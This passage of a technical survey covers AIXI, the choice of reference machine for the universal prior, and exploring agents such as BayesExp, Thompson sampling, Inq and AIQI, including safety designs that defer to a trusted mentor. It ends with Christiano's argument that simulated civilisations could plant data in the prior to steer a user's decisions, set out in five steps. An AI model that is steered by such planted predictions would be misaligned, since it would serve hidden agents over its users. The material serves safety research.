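AIXI can also fail with an ordinary machine. Leike's thesis reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that, for every universal prior, there is a computable environment in which AIXI's value eventually stays 1/2 below the best possible. The agent at some point decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops looking for a better one, so it never finds out if one appears later. In this case the environment is the contrived part, because it must change after that particular agent has stopped exploring.

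Wyeth, a doctoral student whom Hutter advises, defends AIXI in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. He finds it unsurprising that a choice of machine encodes some knowledge. He considers an agent's refusal to run an experiment it judges too risky "a feature not a bug". The agent can't find out in advance whether the risk is real, and if it is, the agent is right to be cautious. He adds that people could correct AIXI's mistaken beliefs by giving it a suitable record of interactions.

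A record of this kind would defeat the threat in the example above, since one harmless deviation is enough. But another threat could copy ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and only then begin to punish deviations. No record shorter than that could refute it. The designers would need to know roughly which threats have substantial weight in the prior, and they can't work that out just from knowing that it is universal. Wyeth's defence is reasonable if the prior encodes knowledge that somebody has, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a universal prior could replace such knowledge.

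### Pessimism without a special machine

Milder threats have short programs on any ordinary machine. One example is "everything continues as before until some simple event first happens, and then the reward is as low as possible forever". Hypotheses that end with the highest possible reward instead have programs of about the same length. Whether the agent is cautious therefore depends partly on how much it has left to gain.

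Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use this effect deliberately in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Suppose the agent expects 0.9 from its usual behaviour, and a new plan might bring 1 forever or the worst reward forever. The plan is worth trying if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 when the worst reward is 0, but only if it is below 1 in 1,000 when the worst reward is −99. An agent that has learned to expect high rewards therefore avoids anything unprecedented.

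Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer as it ages. They prove that the agent eventually does at least roughly as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that its own planning never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Fear of the unknown is a defect in the dogmatic agent, but it makes this agent safer because the mentors do the exploring.

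In a February 2025 forum post, *Take over my project*, Wyeth asked whether the universal prior makes pessimism the right strategy for any agent that a computer can run. His question builds on a known theorem that if inputs come from the universal distribution, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time. For instance, a basic quicksort sorting algorithm is slowest on lists that are already in order. Such lists have very short descriptions, so they make up at least a fixed fraction of the inputs of each length, and their running times dominate the average.

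Something similar might hold for planning. An environment can contain a copy of a computable planner and arrange the worst outcome for whatever the planner does. The environment's program need not be much longer than the planner's. Wyeth suspects that a computable planner should therefore prepare for the worst case and sometimes randomise so that the environment can't anticipate its actions. He describes his notes as mostly proving a rough version of this. He stopped working on them and offered the project to anyone willing to finish it.

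The analogy is imperfect because running times can grow without limit, whereas rewards lie between 0 and 1. A rare input can dominate the average running time if it takes long enough, but an environment with a weight of 2^(−1000) changes a plan's expected value by at most 2^(−1000), however badly the plan does there. A proof that computable agents should be pessimistic would have to show that the environments hostile to a given planner have a substantial total weight, and that weight again depends on the reference machine.

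## Attempts to choose the reference machine

A bad reference machine can make AIXI obey an invented threat, so a theory of rational agents needs a reason to prefer one machine to another. The obvious place to look for one is in how the machines relate to each other.

### Machines that simulate one another

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with two universal machines. One is an ordinary machine with a short description. The other has a string s of a million random bits built in. It prints s if its input starts with 0, and passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine if it starts with 1. The ordinary machine gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), while the other gives it more than 1/2. The ordinary machine's value is clearly better, and Müller wanted a mathematical reason for preferring it.

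His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. The machine with s built in needs one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, which needs about a million bits to do the reverse. Müller turned this into a random walk over all universal machines:

1. Start at any universal machine.
2. Feed it one bit. Its behaviour on the rest of the input defines a new machine, which may or may not be universal.
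3. If both a 0 and a 1 lead to universal machines, toss a fair coin to choose between them. If only one does, choose that one.
4. Repeat from the new machine.

From the machine with s built in, a 0 leads to a machine that can only print s, so the walk always moves to the ordinary machine. The chance of returning directly from there is about 2^(−1,000,000). If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would form a stationary distribution. They could serve as natural weights for averaging all the machines' priors, which would give a prior that didn't depend on any one machine.

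No stationary distribution exists. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each of which simulates the next on nearly all inputs, and compares it to a computer virus. If the chance of leaving the chain is 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, about 58 per cent of the walks that enter the chain never leave it. Such a walk visits each machine only finitely many times, so the long-run share of time it spends at any one machine is zero.

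Müller also proves by symmetry that no stationary distribution exists. A universal machine stays universal if its output strings are renamed by a computable rule, such as flipping the bits at certain fixed positions. If machine V behaves like W after reading certain bits, the renamed V behaves like the renamed W after the same bits. A machine and all its renamed versions would therefore need equal shares in the stationary distribution. There are infinitely many of these versions, so any positive share would make the total infinite. Every machine's share would then have to be zero, and the shares could not add up to 1.

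The rule in this example swaps s with a string of a million 0s. After this renaming, an ordinary machine has a very short program for s but no very short program for the million 0s. Müller interprets renaming as a change in which objects the strings stand for, and argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but so do their renamed versions, so one would need a reason to choose one set over another. In the later *Law without law* (2017), Müller fixes an arbitrary universal machine, because the prior from any of them dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

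### Distance from a standard machine

Limiting the length of translators does little against the dogmatic prior, but it excludes Müller's contrived machine. If the translators to and from some standard machine take at most 100 bits, an accepted machine's prior stays within a factor of 2^100 of the standard prior on every string, so its probability for s is at most about 2^(−999,900).

But suppose someone proposes the renamed machine as the standard. By Müller's symmetry, the rule then accepts the renamed version of every machine it accepted before, with translators of exactly the same lengths. On all of these machines, s is far more probable than a million 0s. Translator lengths measure how far apart two machines are, but they don't determine which machine to measure from or whether the limit should be 100 bits.

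### What Occam's razor contributes

Defenders of the universal prior often appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) calls Occam's razor the key concept for solving induction problems. His *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) combines it with a principle attributed to Epicurus, to keep every explanation that is consistent with the data. If simplicity were an objective property of hypotheses, it might determine their weights without a choice of machine.

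Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor plays any role here. He relies on the theorem, mentioned earlier, that a biased coin yields the same collection of universal priors as a fair one. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12 per cent, while a program of two 0s has only 1 per cent. Any universal prior can therefore be written in a way that doesn't favour short programs.

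Conversely, any probability distribution can be turned into a code that gives its most probable strings the shortest descriptions, so every prior favours simplicity in some language, including the prior that gives s a probability above 1/2. According to Sterkenburg, the universal priors are reliable because of their dominance, which doesn't depend on how one writes them, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. Sterkenburg had already concluded in *Universal prediction* (2018) that the attempt to justify the razor through these priors fails.

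The defenders' best answer is that the complexity weights 2^(−K) are maximal, meaning that no lower semicomputable weighting exceeds them by more than a constant factor. *Algorithmic Information Theory* acknowledges that Occam's razor by itself would allow any decreasing function of K. For example, weights of 4^(−K) favour short programs even more strongly, but double the regret bound for a 20-bit hypothesis to 40 bits. Weights of 1/K² fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. Maximality gives a reason to choose 2^(−K) over these alternatives.

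It can't be used to choose between machines, however, because the complexity weights of every reference machine are maximal in this sense. It also matters less than it seems to, because other mixtures over the same class include M as a term. If M is hypothesis number 1,000 in the mixture with weights 1/(i(i + 1)), its weight is about one in a million, so the mixture's total loss exceeds M's by at most about 20 bits on any data, including data from hypotheses to which the mixture gives very little weight.

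Sterkenburg is right that, for Levin's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, the universal prior's guarantees come almost entirely from dominance. Good weights matter more for a class without a dominant member, such as the computable measures alone.

### Leaving the choice to the data

If the source is computable, predictions from different machines converge with probability one as data accumulate, so perhaps the choice of machine doesn't matter. Another objection to M is that it is uncomputable, and a common reply is that programs can approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence, because computable approximations don't always converge to each other.

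For any computable predictor P, Putnam's recipe constructs a computable sequence on which P's probability for the correct next bit never rises above 1/2. Suppose Q is an equal mixture of P and a predictor that assigns that sequence probability 1. On the same sequence, Q's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor is a finite approximation to the universal prior on some suitably chosen machine, so P and Q both count as approximations.

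Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, lets the data bear on the choice of machine directly. He gives every universal machine U a positive weight H(U), and predicts with the mixture of their priors:

P(x) = Σ H(U) M_U(x).

If Müller's two machines were the only ones and had equal weights, this mixture would give s a probability slightly above 1/4.

Young proves that the mixtures over all universal machines are exactly the original universal priors, so averaging over machines produces a prior that some single machine would also have produced. Young acknowledges that his method depends on the weights H just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

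Young's method adds a way to learn from a set of separate sequences, such as a collection of documents. After each document, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the machines that predicted it well. Suppose a machine with a weight of 2^(−100) generates 1,000 documents independently. The method's total log loss exceeds that machine's by at most 100 bits, or 0.1 bits per document. If a predictor restarted from the same prior for every document, the bound on the excess would be 100 bits per document, or 100,000 in total. Young objects to joining the documents into one long sequence because their order might introduce information that isn't in the documents themselves.

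So if one source produces all the documents, the starting weights on the machines eventually stop mattering, but they still have to be chosen before the first document arrives.

### No free lunch for learning to learn

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why they can't come entirely from earlier experience.

They imagine an unknown function f that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible value for f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But the function

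x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits, and it gives f(0) = 9.

One recommendation from learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, because a large class is likely to contain some that fit the data by accident. The function f(x) = x is one of 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the rival is one of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Since the two classes are the same size, size is no reason to prefer the first, even though the second looks as if it was chosen to include the rival.

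By the same counting argument, a record of earlier problems does not favour straight lines for the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues number all the possible functions, so that a series of problems becomes a single function from each problem's number to the number of its solution. When the counting argument is applied to this larger function, each possible function is the solution to the next problem in an equal share of the remaining possibilities, however many problems someone has already solved completely.

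They make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function, and all possible functions are equally common. Each day the creatures are tested on one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly, but only one in 19 survives a test on a new number on the fourth day, the same share as on the first day. Natural selection can't produce creatures that generalise unless the original population already favoured some functions.

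Real chemistry favours some functions over others. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that simple circuits compute would be more common from the start. Young's method likewise needs uneven weights before it processes any documents.

### Program length relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving up the search for an absolute standard of simplicity and favouring what is accessible, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A predictor should do about as well as any method that someone in its position could use, but it needn't match a program with next year's sports results written into it.

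How accessible something is depends on what one already has. *Hamlet* can be specified by its full text, by a compressed file, by a command that downloads it, or by the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues use the term "information vantage point" for all the information that someone has.

To formalise this, they give the reference machine a second read-only input tape, called the oracle, which contains the available information q. Unlike the halting oracles of earlier sections, it need not hold anything uncomputable. One can picture it as a snapshot of a computer's disks and the web. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when q is on the oracle tape and coin flips fill the program tape. If q contains an interpreter for a programming language, a program can give the interpreter's address instead of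 including its code. An address on a terabyte disk takes about 40 bits, whereas the interpreter itself might take thousands or millions.

Now consider a rival predictor with code p. The information that p holds about the data x, beyond what is in q, is

I(p : x) = log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

where M^(p,q) is the prior with both p and q on the oracle tape. This is the number of bits by which the total log loss on x would fall if p were added to the available information. Their main theorem is that, for any data x,

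loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + constant,

where the constant depends only on the reference machine.

The proof uses dominance again. With p on the oracle tape, a random program has a fixed chance of running p, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a constant times the probability the rival assigns to x. Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

The older bound was the length of the rival's shortest program. If a rival's code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound is about a million bits, while the new one is close to zero. The new bound is large only if the code contains information about the data that q lacks.

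A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such code. If a program of ℓ bits writes p using q and any number of random bits, the expected information that p holds about x is at most ℓ bits plus a constant. The program can exceed this limit by luck, but a 20-bit program has only about a one in a billion chance, up to a constant factor, of writing code that holds 50 bits of information about x. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that if human thought is computable, nobody who starts from q can design a predictor that does much better than M^q, except by luck.

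### How much arbitrariness remains

In Müller's example, the proposal gives a reason to reject the contrived machine that doesn't depend on calling it unnatural. If s isn't on the oracle tape, a predictor based on that machine would beat M^q on s by about a million bits, but only because its code already contains s. If s is on the tape, a short program can print it by giving its address, so a much higher probability for s is reasonable.

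Ebtekar and colleagues concede that if q is finite, their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine, one with q built in. They still have to choose an underlying machine to read the tapes, and suggest that people could agree on one that keeps the constants small. They expect this choice to matter little, since anyone who prefers another machine can store an interpreter for it in q.

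The arrangement of information on the oracle tape matters too. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a book in this library are as long as the book, so the library is useless unless some books have a special place, such as *Hamlet* on an altar. Whoever fills the oracle tape similarly decides which files get short addresses. Moving a file to an address ten bits shorter multiplies the weight of the programs that use it by 1,024.

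One also has to decide whether to put past data on the oracle tape. Suppose the past data are a long run of 0s. If the predictor treats them as the beginning of the sequence, its probability that the next bit is a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If they are on the oracle tape and prediction starts afresh, the probability that the first new bit is a 1 stays above a fixed minimum, however long the run was. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a predictor starting afresh has to compete with predictors that are judged only on the new data, and one of these might predict a 1 straight away. The explanation is sound, but someone with a particular body of information still has to choose between the two predictions.

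So the arbitrariness is smaller, and it now concerns what someone knows and how they store it. M^q may still predict badly, since the theorem guarantees only that nobody with the same information could have done much better.

### From predictions to actions

Ebtekar and colleagues restrict the theorem to log loss. It fails when a predictor must guess 0 or 1 for each bit instead of giving probabilities, because "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" can beat M^q by a wide margin without containing any information about the sequence. They speculate that there might be a bound for other losses that also counts the information in a halting oracle for programs that use q.

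Even low regret under log loss doesn't guarantee that an agent will act well, as the dogmatic prior showed. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that AIXI-like models based on M^q could help researchers anticipate the behaviour of future AI systems, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that such an agent's actions will be good.

The earlier environments A, which rewards "left", and B, which rewards "right", show that no similar theorem can hold for policies in general. Suppose the first action determines all later rewards, and nothing in q indicates which environment is the real one. "Go left" and "go right" are both very short programs that anyone could use and that contain no information about the environment, yet one of them earns the maximum reward. An agent that goes left with probability b has a value of b in A and 1 − b in B, so in at least one environment it earns less than the better program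 by at least half the available reward. This holds for any prior, and later data cannot make up the loss. An agent can hope to match the better program in both environments only if it can try one action and still go back to the other.

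## Agents that explore more than AIXI

AIXI can pull a lever for a reward of 1/2 for its whole lifetime because it never checks whether the button next to it gives more, even when a useless press would lose it almost no reward. Several researchers have designed agents that explore more than AIXI does. In the long run these agents do well with any positive prior weights, though they may do themselves great harm before then.

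### Three kinds of optimality in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define the gap at each step as the difference in value between the best policy for the true environment and the agent's policy, both starting from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment of the class, the gap tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average of all the gaps so far. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap at step t to tend to zero as t grows.

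Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and a policy plays the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With γ = 0.99, the gap is at least 0.01 at each of these steps, so it doesn't converge to zero and the policy is not strongly optimal. The policy is still weakly optimal, because the average gap does converge to zero. In the first million steps, for example, the policy plays the bad machine only 20 times, and the average gap is at most 0.00002. The policy isn't optimal in mean, because nothing in this example is random and the expected gap therefore equals the actual gap.

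### Why AIXI stops exploring

In 2010 Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. He showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class is weakly optimal in it. The proof uses the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this happens, which can be put in terms of the lever and the button. The lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The button either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The prior assigns a weight of 1/2 to the button always giving 0, and a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …. The discount factor is 0.9.

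At step 0 the button gives a reward with probability 1/4. If it doesn't, the agent can go back to the lever for a value of 0.45. Pressing is therefore worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the lever. If the agent presses at step 100 and gets nothing, that rules out every i up to 100 and raises the weight of "never" to 102/103. Another press is then worth at most about 0.455, however long the agent waits. This is less than the lever's 0.5, so the agent never presses again. By the same calculation, any failed press from step 9 onwards ends the agent's exploration, so it will press at most ten times without success.

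In an environment where the button starts giving reward only after the last of these presses, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the button never gave reward. It therefore behaves the same way and receives a reward of 1/2 forever when it could have received 1. Other weights would change the number of presses, but by Orseau's theorem no choice of weights makes the agent weakly optimal in the full class.

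### Strong optimality needs random choices

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy of any kind, Bayesian or not, is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, if the discount weights are computable. With γ = 0.99, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a strongly optimal policy acts in an environment where the lever always pays 1/2 and the button always pays 0.
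2. The next 29 steps always carry just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so 29 presses in a row open a gap of at least 1/8. After some step T, the policy must therefore never press 29 times in a row.
3. Construct a second environment that is the same up to T. After that, the button still pays 0 at first, but from the 29th consecutive press onwards it pays 1.
4. The policy never finds this out and gets at most 1/2. Pressing the button at every step would be worth at least 3/4, so the gap is at least 1/4 forever.

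Step 3 depends on knowing T in advance, which is possible only if the policy makes no random choices. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, even though that probability tends to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used random exploration to build an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At every step it has a small chance of taking the next action of an expedition, and this chance grows with the information it expects to gain. It decides again at each step because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly open a large gap. The theorem requires the agent's horizon to stay bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

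Even weak optimality can be impossible for an agent that is too patient. Lattimore and Hutter show that with discount weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. At step t, such an agent looks about t steps ahead and may have to explore for that long to find anything useful. If it does so repeatedly, the share of its time spent exploring does not shrink towards zero.

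### BayesExp

Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp adds phases of exploration to AIXI. It measures information gain by how far the weights on environments move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ w(ν | after) · log₂ (w(ν | after) / w(ν | before)).

The agent also has a threshold ε that falls towards zero over time. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the procedure:

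1. Calculate the largest information gain that any policy can expect over the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a share ε of the remaining discount weight.
2. If it exceeds ε, follow the policy that achieves it for one effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, take AIXI's action for one step.
4. Repeat.

If the prior has finite entropy, BayesExp can gain only a finite amount of information, so its exploration phases become rarer. Between these phases, its beliefs about every course of action are approximately correct, whereas AIXI's beliefs are guaranteed to converge only for the actions it takes. BayesExp is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

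### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a method for playing slot machines that William Thompson proposed in 1933. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights, then draw again.

The posterior weight of the true environment doesn't tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and testing the policy that is best in it. If a false environment predicts higher reward, the agent will eventually draw that environment too and find that the prediction is wrong. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments with positive weights. Unlike the theorem for BayesExp, theirs doesn't limit how fast the horizon may grow.

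Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In their example, a reward may lie at the end of a two-step path that never actually opens. The agent keeps drawing environments in which the path is open. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the drawn environment's policy and takes the second. With γ = 0.99, its value falls about 0.005 short of the optimum infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Aslanides and colleagues call it weakly optimal, as do Cohen, Catt and Hutter in both their papers, but the 2016 theorem proves optimality in mean, and neither property implies the other.

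If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, and the discount weights are suitable, the average undiscounted reward of Thompson sampling approaches the best average that any policy could earn. Leike and colleagues call such an environment recoverable, meaning that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy loses an amount of value that tends to zero as t grows.

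### AIQI: a mixture over returns

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dispense with the prior over environments. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. It uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, each of which gives probabilities for the return from the history and the next action. AIQI then works like this:

1. For each available action, calculate the return that the mixture expects.
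2. Take the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small fixed probability τ, choose an action at random.
3. Once the actual return is known, H steps later, use it to update the weights on the predictors.

Because of this delay, AIQI keeps several mixtures and uses them in turn, so the result of each mixture's last prediction is available before it makes the next. The agent never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

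Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays at or below ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their conditions allow at most one random choice in 10,000 steps on average, and require a return horizon of 917 steps and at least 1,307 mixtures. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI makes random choices.

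The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which is a more demanding condition for AIQI than for AIXI. AIXI needs a positive weight on the true environment, whereas AIQI needs one on the correct predictor of its own returns. That predictor depends on how AIQI will behave, which in turn depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy this circular condition using reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

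AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it may choose the actions that were best for that policy. For some classes of environments, AIXI would learn to act optimally from such a history and AIQI would not.

### What the weights still determine

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all need a prior that gives the true environment positive weight. The proofs for BayesExp and Inq also use a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues ensure in their 2019 paper by choosing weights that decrease slightly faster than 2^(−K). As long as these conditions hold, changing the weights affects how long the agents take to learn but not how well they perform in the limit.

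The original lever-and-button example, in which one press reveals whether the button ever gives a reward, shows how these agents differ from AIXI. In the table, γ is 0.99, BayesExp's threshold at step t is 1/t bits, and Thompson sampling uses a horizon of 459 steps.

| Prior odds against a paying button | First press by AIXI | First press by BayesExp | First press by Thompson sampling, on average |
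|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 1 | step 1 | step 1 | after about 29,000 steps |
| 128 to 1 | never | step 16 | after about 59,000 steps |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | never | about step 47,000 | after about 459 million steps |

The exploring agents press in every row, but the delays can be very long. The 2019 paper's bound on Inq's exploration is proportional to 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. If that weight falls from 2^(−20) to 2^(−120) and the prior's entropy stays the same, the bound increases by a factor of 2^100. The squared-error bound for predictions increases only sixfold for the same change, because it depends on the logarithm of the weight.

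These delays matter because the agents discount the future. A guarantee that takes effect after 459 million steps is practically useless to a new agent with γ = 0.99. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they think finite-time guarantees are probably impossible without further assumptions.

Exploring can also leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Leike and colleagues imagine a set of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first machine pays 0.995 and there are 100 candidates for the best one, a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 and equal weights on the candidates plays only the first. Thompson sampling tries about 50 other machines before it finds the best one. Even if it could rule out each of these after a single play, it would need about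 10,000 more steps to make up the loss.

A little exploration can be enough, though. Leike and colleagues point out that AIXI's class contains the mixture ξ, so one can give ξ a prior weight of 99.9 per cent. This weight never changes, so the Thompson agent acts exactly as a Bayesian agent would in 99.9 per cent of its horizons, yet it is still optimal in mean. In the other horizons it follows the best policy for some other environment and collects evidence that AIXI would never have collected. It then makes good use of this evidence when it returns to AIXI's formula.

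### Grid worlds

Aslanides and colleagues compared several of these agents in small simulated mazes. Most of their experiments used a grid of 10 × 10 tiles in which one tile, the dispenser, gave the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. The agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It started in a corner and could sense only which neighbouring tiles were walls. In the simplest version, it knew the map but not where the dispenser was, so it had one hypothesis for each tile, all equally weighted. The agents planned six steps ahead with 600 random simulations per decision, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

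Thompson sampling, which has the better guarantee, did worse than a Bayesian agent that planned with the whole mixture. It drew a location for the dispenser, and the best policy for that location was to walk there and wait for the rest of the horizon, so it searched the maze slowly. If the location was more than six steps away, its planner couldn't find a route. The Bayesian agent kept moving because each empty tile it visited made the remaining tiles more likely to hold the dispenser. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per decision and planned ten steps ahead, because planning with one environment takes less computation than planning with a mixture.

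Both the class and the weights affected the results. The Bayesian agent explored more of the maze and earned significantly more reward when it was also uncertain about the layout and the number of dispensers. With either class, though, it had mostly stopped exploring by about step 150. In a larger 20 × 20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. Another agent always acted on the first hypothesis not yet refuted, in an order that put dispensers near the starting corner first. In mazes without randomness, this agent did much better than the Bayesian agent with equal weights. It searched nearby tiles thoroughly, while the Bayesian agent often went deep into the maze too early.

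In 2019 Cohen and colleagues added Inq and BayesExp to the comparison, with the same planning settings. Both performed about as well as Thompson sampling on the 10 × 10 grid. They did better than it on a 20 × 20 grid, probably because they always had a reason to visit new tiles. These experiments all concern speed in small worlds, where the most harmful event described is bumping into a wall.

### Curiosity and traps

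An agent that falls into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 counts as optimal from then on, because even the best policy could do no better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noted this defect when they introduced their definitions. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that the search for optimality itself leads agents into traps.

They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose a strongly optimal agent has endless opportunities to carry out some computable plan but does so only five times. Another computable environment is identical until the agent carries out the plan a sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this heaven, so it would not be optimal in that environment. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. If a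 plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

Their theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if opportunities to cause the event take up a positive share of all steps. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if there is a heaven. AIQI does too, because its random choices give each finite sequence of actions a fixed positive chance of occurring at every opportunity.

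The dogmatic prior makes AIXI obey an invented threat of hell. An asymptotically optimal agent has the opposite problem, because it must investigate every invented promise of heaven, however little weight that promise has. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something huge.

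Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. Suppose the first press of the button is irreversible and gives a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, with odds of 64 to 1 against the good outcome. AIXI keeps pulling the lever, because it would press the button only if the good outcome were more probable than the bad one. With the settings in the table, BayesExp presses at step 9 and Thompson sampling after about 29,000 steps on average, although both estimate a 98 per cent chance of receiving 0 forever.

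AIXI's defenders can reply, much as Wyeth did, that an agent with a good prior can tell which experiments to avoid. But then the exact weights matter again. If the reference machine made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of the good outcome, AIXI would press the button at once. Universality guarantees only that both hypotheses have positive weight, which is not enough to distinguish a dangerous button from a safe one.

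Cohen and colleagues propose getting the missing knowledge from a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own, but sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control tends to zero. The proof requires a bounded horizon and positive weights on both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone who can be trusted to avoid the traps. In a simple test environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

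## The argument that simulated worlds distort the universal prior

The dogmatic prior misleads AIXI because its designer built a threat into the reference machine. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may mislead its users even on an ordinary reference machine. Some short programs describe whole universes, and the inhabitants of those universes may want to influence anyone who uses the prior to make decisions. Writers on the subject call the prior "malign" if such agents can steer its predictions.

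### From simple universes to false predictions

The argument has five steps:

1. Short programs can generate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in M, so a program may simulate billions of years of history before it prints anything.
2. Some inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They realise that a program that simulates their universe and prints some part of it has substantial weight in the universal prior.
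3. Some of them want to influence people in other universes who use this prior for important decisions. They work out what data such a user will have seen, and write those data in places from which a short program might take its output.
4. A program that reads from one of these places predicts the user's data correctly, so it gains weight as less accurate hypotheses lose theirs.
5. When the user reaches an important decision, the inhabitants write something else, chosen to make her decide as they would like.

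These inhabitants, the simulators, affect the user's universe only by changing the probability that M gives to the next bit, which the user relies on. The argument doesn't require most civilisations to do this. If one in a thousand does, this reduces the hypothesis's weight about as much as making its program ten bits longer.

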